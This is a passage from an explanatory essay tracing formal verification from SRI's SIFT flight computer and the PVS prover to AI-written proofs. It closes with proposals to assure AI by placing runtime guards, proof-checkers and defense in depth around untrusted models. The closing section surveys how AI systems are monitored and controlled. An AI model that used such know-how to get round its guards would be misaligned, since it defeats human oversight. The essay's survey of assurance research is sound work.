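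SRI delivered the machine to NASA's Langley Research Center with a demonstration in which SIFT flew a simulated T-39 jet on a landing approach. The simulation ran slower than real time because the computer simulating the aircraft was not powerful enough. The flight-control program was also much simpler than SRI had hoped, since adapting a real one would have taken too much work.

The debugging also used up the resources for the planned fault-injection tests, in which the team was to introduce faults systematically and measure how SIFT detected and recovered from them. The measurements would have provided rates for the reliability model. The team showed that the necessary equipment worked but never ran the tests. When SRI delivered the machine, it also had not fully proved that recovery worked correctly.

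### Rechecking the clock algorithm

The hand proof about clocks came from a paper by Lamport and Melliar-Smith, which SRI issued in 1982 and the *Journal of the ACM* published in 1985. One of its three methods, the interactive convergence algorithm, does not require the computers to agree on a common list of readings. Each computer periodically does the following:

1. It measures the difference between its own clock and each of the others.
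2. It replaces any difference larger than a fixed cutoff with zero.
3. It averages all the differences, counting zero for its own clock, and adjusts its clock by the result.

Suppose the cutoff is 340 microseconds, and a computer finds the three other clocks 20 microseconds ahead, 30 behind and 5,000 ahead. It averages 0, 20, −30 and 0, and sets its clock back by 2.5 microseconds.

A faulty clock can still do some harm by showing different times, all within the cutoff, to different computers. Rushby and von Henke (1989), in *Formal Verification of a Fault Tolerant Clock Synchronization Algorithm*, explain why the harm is limited. Let n be the number of clocks and m the number of faulty ones. Let δ be the largest permitted difference between two good clocks, ε the largest error in reading a clock, and Δ the cutoff. Two working computers' estimates of a good clock differ by at most 2ε, but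 their estimates of a faulty clock can differ by as much as δ + 2Δ. Their averages therefore differ by at most

[(n − m) × 2ε + m × (δ + 2Δ)] ÷ n.

The good clocks stay within δ of each other if this is no more than δ. The cutoff must also be at least δ + ε, or the computers would disregard good clocks. Combining the two conditions gives

δ ≥ 2nε ÷ (n − 3m),

which is possible only if n is greater than 3m, the same threshold as for the Byzantine generals. With four clocks and one fault, δ must be at least eight times the reading error. With six clocks, it need only be four times. This simple version ignores the drift of the clocks between adjustments and the time the procedure takes.

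In 1985, Ricky Butler of NASA and two colleagues published values measured in tests on SIFT. The computers adjusted their clocks every 104.8 milliseconds. The error in reading a clock was at most 66.1 microseconds and typically under 15. Based on these and other measurements, good clocks should stay within 134 microseconds of one another if no clock is faulty, and within 271 if one is. The 271 microseconds is more than five times the roughly 50 in the 1978 design, but less than a tenth of a subframe.

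Rushby and von Henke began checking the published proof in 1988 because they wanted to build a system that used the algorithm. *Formal Verification of Algorithms for Critical Systems* (Rushby and von Henke, 1993) reports that they studied the proof for several days but could not convince themselves of every detail. When they worked through it with EHDM, they found errors in the proof of the main theorem and in four of its five lemmas.

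The main theorem is that good clocks always stay less than δ apart. Its proof is by induction, from each period between adjustments to the next. To simplify the calculations, Lamport and Melliar-Smith left out very small quantities and wrote "approximately less than". As a result, the induction step started with a difference less than δ but ended with one less than or *about* δ, which is not enough to begin the next step.

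Rushby and von Henke restored the missing quantities and used exact inequalities, which they found simplified the proof. With SIFT's values, the terms they added increase the bound by only about a hundredth of a microsecond. The corrected proof shows that this excess does not accumulate over the roughly 340,000 clock adjustments SIFT makes in a ten-hour flight. If it did, it would grow to more than three milliseconds, longer than a whole subframe.

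Another error required a change to the algorithm's stated assumptions. The proof relied on a good clock keeping accurate time, but this was guaranteed only for a limited interval. Nothing prevented a computer from measuring a clock difference so large that it pointed to a time outside that interval, when the clock might behave in any way. Rushby and von Henke added a requirement that the measured difference never exceed the time set aside for synchronization, which was 3.2 milliseconds in SIFT. Whoever builds the clock-reading hardware must ensure this. They also added two limits on the algorithm's timing, which SIFT's values meet easily.

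The algorithm was sound and did not change. The errors were in its analysis and in the stated conditions for using it. Rushby and von Henke credit Lamport and Melliar-Smith with the substance of the corrected argument. They also point out that the "social process" had missed these errors, even though the paper was unusually precise and had appeared in a respected journal.

Their mechanical check also missed errors at first. They treated one of the false lemmas as an axiom, and EHDM accepted proofs of the other four. They began to suspect the published proof only when they tried to derive that lemma from the definition of a good clock. Their verification covers the algorithm rather than a program that implements it, and it treats time as continuous, whereas real clocks advance in ticks.

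Rushby and von Henke invited users of other provers to repeat their work. Young (1992) did so at Computational Logic, a company in Austin, Texas, in *Verifying the Interactive Convergence Clock Synchronization Algorithm Using the Boyer-Moore Theorem Prover*. Young followed their sequence of lemmas closely, so the result was an independent check of their reasoning rather than a new proof. Young found a mistake in their definition of a good clock, which required the clock's error to be strictly less than a limit proportional to the maximum drift. For perfect clocks the limit would be zero, and no clock would count as good because no error could be less than zero. Rushby and von Henke changed "less than" to "at most", and later used EHDM to check that their axioms were consistent.

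EHDM had also flagged a circular argument, because part of the proof of the main theorem cited the theorem itself. Rushby and von Henke explained that this was harmless, because the proof used the theorem for one period to establish it for the next. The Boyer-Moore prover rejects even apparent circularity, so Young rewrote that part to state which period each step relied on, and the prover accepted it.

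## How does PVS check a design, and where does such proof stand now?

Two of SRI's early problems came from statements that people had entered as axioms. In 1983, reviewers found faulty axioms for ordinary arithmetic in the SIFT specification, and Rushby and von Henke at first gave their prover a false lemma about clocks as an axiom. SRI's next system, PVS (Prototype Verification System), helps prevent some mistakes of this kind. SRI began developing PVS in 1990 and first released it publicly in 1993 (Owre, Rushby and colleagues, *PVS*, 1998). It combines a specification language with a theorem prover so closely that just reading a specification can require proofs.

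Work on flight control shaped the design of PVS. *Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Architectures* (Owre, Rushby and colleagues, 1995) draws lessons from proofs about a model "reliable computing platform" for aircraft and about a commercial avionics processor. Finished proofs often had to be modified because an assumption or a requirement changed. These proofs were long and intricate, and the person modifying one was often not its author. PVS therefore had to support proofs that other people could understand, rerun and repair.

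### A type checker that asks for proofs

A type is a class of values, such as whole numbers or names. Programming languages check types to reject nonsense like adding a number to a name. In PVS a type can also carry a condition. In *A Brief Overview of PVS*, Owre and Shankar give the standard example of division, which PVS defines so that the divisor must belong to the type of nonzero real numbers.

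Suppose a specification contains 1/(x − y), where x and y are real numbers. Their difference might be zero, so PVS generates a proof obligation, a statement the author must prove before the specification counts as well formed. Here the statement is that x and y differ at that point in the specification. If the surrounding formula begins "if x is greater than y", the prover proves this automatically. If nothing in the specification implies that x and y differ, the proof fails, which shows the author that an assumption is missing.

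The bound on SIFT's clocks, δ ≥ 2nε ÷ (n − 3m), is a realistic example. The divisor is 1 with four clocks and one fault, but 0 with three clocks and one fault, which leaves the formula undefined. Anyone who entered it into PVS would have to prove that n ≠ 3m, which follows immediately from the requirement that n > 3m.

Checking such types can require proving a condition as hard as any theorem, so no algorithm can settle every type check. According to *A Tutorial Introduction to PVS* (Crow, Owre and colleagues, 1995), the prover handles most obligations automatically and the user proves the rest. The same mechanism can protect an invariant, a condition that must hold throughout a system's operation. For example, a designer could define a type of SIFT timetables in which no vote shares a subframe with the broadcast it depends on. Every operation that produces a timetable would then need a proof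 that it follows this rule.

### How people and programs share the work

The tutorial's main example is an electronic phone book. Crow and colleagues model it as a function that assigns a phone number to every possible name, with a special value, n0, for people who have none. Adding an entry produces a new function that differs from the old one only at that name. Deleting an entry sets the name back to n0. A specification only has to state what the program should do, so it doesn't matter that this would be a very wasteful way to write the program.

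Next they test the specification with what they call formal challenges, general statements that should follow if the specification is right. One is that if you add a name and number to the book and then look up the name, you get that number back. PVS proves this for every book, name and number after a single command, `grind`, which substitutes the definitions and simplifies the result.

Another challenge, that adding an entry and then deleting it always restores the original book, sounds just as reasonable but is false. The name may already have had a number, which the new entry overwrote. A theorem prover can expose this behavior, but a person has to decide whether the phone book should work that way.

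Harder proofs need more guidance from the user. PVS shows what remains to be proved, the user picks a command, and the prover either finishes that part or returns one or more smaller goals. PVS has about 20 basic commands and a similar number of strategies that combine them. The user typically chooses the main steps, such as what to do induction on. Decision procedures, which are algorithms that always settle questions of a certain limited kind, then handle the equalities and simple inequalities that make up most of the detail.

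Model checking needs even less guidance. It searches every state that a finite model can reach and reports any that breaks the requirement. Most real systems have far too many states, or infinitely many, so the user first has to shrink the model. PVS can do part of this by predicate abstraction, which replaces detailed values with yes-or-no facts about them. SIFT's rule for reporting a suspect computer depended only on whether an error count had passed a threshold, so that one fact could replace the count. Because the smaller model would no longer hold the count, it would have to allow for any new error crossing the threshold. It would then cover everything the real design can do, and possibly more, so if it never reaches a bad state, the real design can't either.

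### What the proofs caught

The AAMP5 was a processor with about 500,000 transistors that Rockwell's Collins division designed for avionics. Each of its instructions ran as a short internal program called microcode. The processor also started new instructions before finishing earlier ones, which made it fast but hard to reason about. In 1995, Steven Miller of Collins and Mandayam Srivas of SRI reported on an attempt to prove that the microcode did what the programmer's manual described. Their teams specified 108 of the 209 instructions and verified the microcode for 11 of them.

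They found two microcode errors while writing the specification, before proving anything. Collins had also left two other errors in the microcode as a test. The company had discovered one of these only after making the first chips, and it expected reviews, testing and simulation to miss the other. The proofs exposed both. This is better evidence than the SIFT project could offer, since SRI did not choose the planted errors and the design was a commercial one that nobody had simplified to make proof easier. But the proofs covered 11 instructions, about a twentieth of the set.

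Patrick Lincoln and Rushby used PVS on an agreement algorithm at about the same time. The Byzantine Generals threshold of 3m + 1 computers is calculated as if every fault were the worst kind. Philip Thambidurai and You-Keun Park had proposed counting three kinds separately: *asymmetric* faults, the Byzantine kind; *symmetric* faults, which send every computer the same wrong value; and *benign* faults, which every working computer can detect. They published a modified version of the Byzantine Generals algorithm with an informal proof, but Lincoln and Rushby reported in 1993 that the modified algorithm was wrong.

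The trouble lay in how it handled obvious errors. A computer that received a plainly bad message passed on the value "error", and votes ignored errors. With more than two rounds of messages, this could silence the working computers. Suppose that a working computer truthfully reports "error" and several others truthfully repeat it. The vote discards all these reports, and an invented value from a single faulty computer wins because nothing else is left. Lincoln and Rushby's corrected algorithm distinguishes an error that a computer detects from one that another computer reports. With a asymmetric, s symmetric and b benign faults, and m + 1 rounds, it works if

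n > 2a + 2s + b + m, where m is at least a.

With two rounds, seven computers can therefore tolerate one fault of each kind at once. The original algorithm would need ten computers to tolerate three faults.

Owre and colleagues noted in 1998 that fault-tolerance mechanisms can make up half the software in a flight-control system and can become its main source of failure.

NASA's Langley center became one of the heaviest users of PVS and built large libraries of mathematics for it, including calculus, vectors and trigonometry, which it needed for its work on air traffic. In 2000 Víctor Carreño and César Muñoz used PVS to analyze an algorithm that warns pilots when an aircraft landing on a parallel runway strays toward them. NASA later used PVS to prove properties of DAIDALUS, which helps drone pilots stay clear of other aircraft and serves as a reference implementation for a US industry standard.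 Its programmers wrote the working software separately, in Java and C++, and compared its results with those of the PVS model on test cases. The running code has therefore been tested against the proved algorithm but still not proved to match it, a gap that SIFT's proof also had.

PVS does not stop users from assuming axioms that contradict one another. In 2006 Lee Pike published a note showing that some of the axioms in one of Rushby's own PVS verifications of algorithms that run to a fixed timetable were contradictory. PVS had correctly checked every step of the proof, but anything can be proved from contradictory axioms, so the check established nothing about any real system. Pike also supplied corrected axioms and checked in PVS that they were consistent. The usual way to show consistency is to give one concrete example that satisfies all the axioms, which is impossible if they conflict.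 PVS supports this with a feature called theory interpretation, but users have to choose to run the check.

SRI distributes PVS as open-source software, and NASA's libraries remain available for it, but recent work on the same problems often uses other provers. In *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection*, AP, Babu and John (2025) used the Rocq prover to develop a program that chooses among redundant sensors, in a project partly funded by India's space agency. They generated the program's code from the verified definitions, which avoids a separate, unproved translation. They also proved limits on what any such voter can do. If good sensors may be off by as much as δ, a sensor that is off by 3δ can escape detection. Suppose it reads 3δ above the true value and all the others read δ above the true value. Good sensors would give the same readings if the true value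 were 2δ higher and the first sensor read δ too high while the others read δ too low. Their proof excludes Byzantine faults and assumes that the voter's own hardware interface works.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the labor that proofs required limited their use. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal-methods company.

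The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, which runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Each fuzz test contains a small program that feeds an input to the library, and Anthropic turned these tests into specifications. The proof covers every input up to a size limit, not just those the fuzzer tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code).

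According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, which is more than 30 lines per instruction. Rocq checks the proofs, so no person needs to read them. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

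Verifying compiled code removes an assumption that SRI had to make for SIFT, that the compiler translates the program correctly. Other assumptions remain. The guarantees hold for inputs under 64 megabytes, at 239 specified entry points, in a mathematical model of Linux and of processors that use the RISC-V instruction set. Most desktop computers and servers use other instruction sets, so the code they run is not the code that Claude verified. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of a whole program for x86, which most PCs use and which is more complicated than RISC-V.

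The property is also modest, since an image decoder that never crashed but returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. In one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard, but few libraries have a standard that precise.

People still have to judge whether a specification requires the right thing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Function Contracts and Beyond* how a proof can succeed and be nearly useless. Suppose a function adds an item to a list, but its specification guarantees only that the result is *some* list. The function meets this specification, but that guarantee gives no information about the list's contents or length, so it is not enough to prove that the next step of a program using the function is safe. Their AI-assisted system, Accord, revises specifications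 and proofs together to avoid such gaps. It established memory safety for 259 C functions.

Human reviewers took between ten minutes and eight hours per case to check whether the specifications matched the requirements. One reviewer investigated why the generated specification for a cryptographic module allowed calls only in a certain order, and found that the code could read past the end of its memory. The proof was valid for callers that followed that order. Tolmach and Klaus conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. SRI had the same bottleneck in 1983, when expert reviewers needed a day and a half to understand SIFT's top-level specification.

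### Can the methods reach AI itself?

All these proofs are about conventional programs, including the ones an AI wrote. Much of Rushby's recent work, with Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, is on systems that contain learned components. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) starts from the principle behind SIFT, that testing is not enough and engineers must know how a system works, how it fails and why it has its critical properties. Engineers can know this about traditional software but not about a neural network, so Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the network as an untrusted black box and put a guard outside it that checks its behavior as it runs.

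A simple example is the robot that inspects a nuclear store in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025). A small controller slows the robot down if radiation passes one threshold. If radiation passes a higher threshold, the robot halts and waits for retrieval. The controller needs only a dose reading and a battery level, and it has few enough states for model checking.

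A guard for a self-driving car has to know where the pedestrians are, and only machine learning can reliably find them in a camera image. In *Models Are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that nobody can assure the accuracy of a picture of the world built this way. They propose defense in depth, with several differing guards, so that no single failure causes an accident. General-purpose language models are even harder to assure, because for much of their work nobody can specify a correct answer. Training can suppress bad outputs, but Bloomfield and Rushby think it leaves huge numbers of individually rare defects. They call "aligning" such opaque systems intractable and want engineers to work on using AI safely rather than on making AI itself safe.

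*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is more ambitious. Its core authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. It proposes three components: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm, so the world model may include uncertainty.

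The framework includes verification at run time, so an untrusted AI could propose an action along with a proof that the action is safe, and a small, trusted program could check the proof before the action was taken. This does not require anyone to understand a neural network's inner workings. It is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's guard, and it uses the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since backed the approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program directed by Dalrymple.

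Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) called such proposals speculative in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Claude's 180 million lines came later, and they largely answer the doubt about whether machines could ever produce proofs on the necessary scale. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can build an accurate world model. Engineers can model a processor's instruction set almost exactly because people designed it and wrote down its definition. Nobody has a comparable definition of traffic, let alone of how people will respond to an AI system's advice. I think the main disagreement is over whether a model of such things can be accurate enough to make a proof about it worthwhile.

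It also matters for Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, because a guard that relies on machine learning has its own model of the world. They ask that such guards be different in kind from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable.
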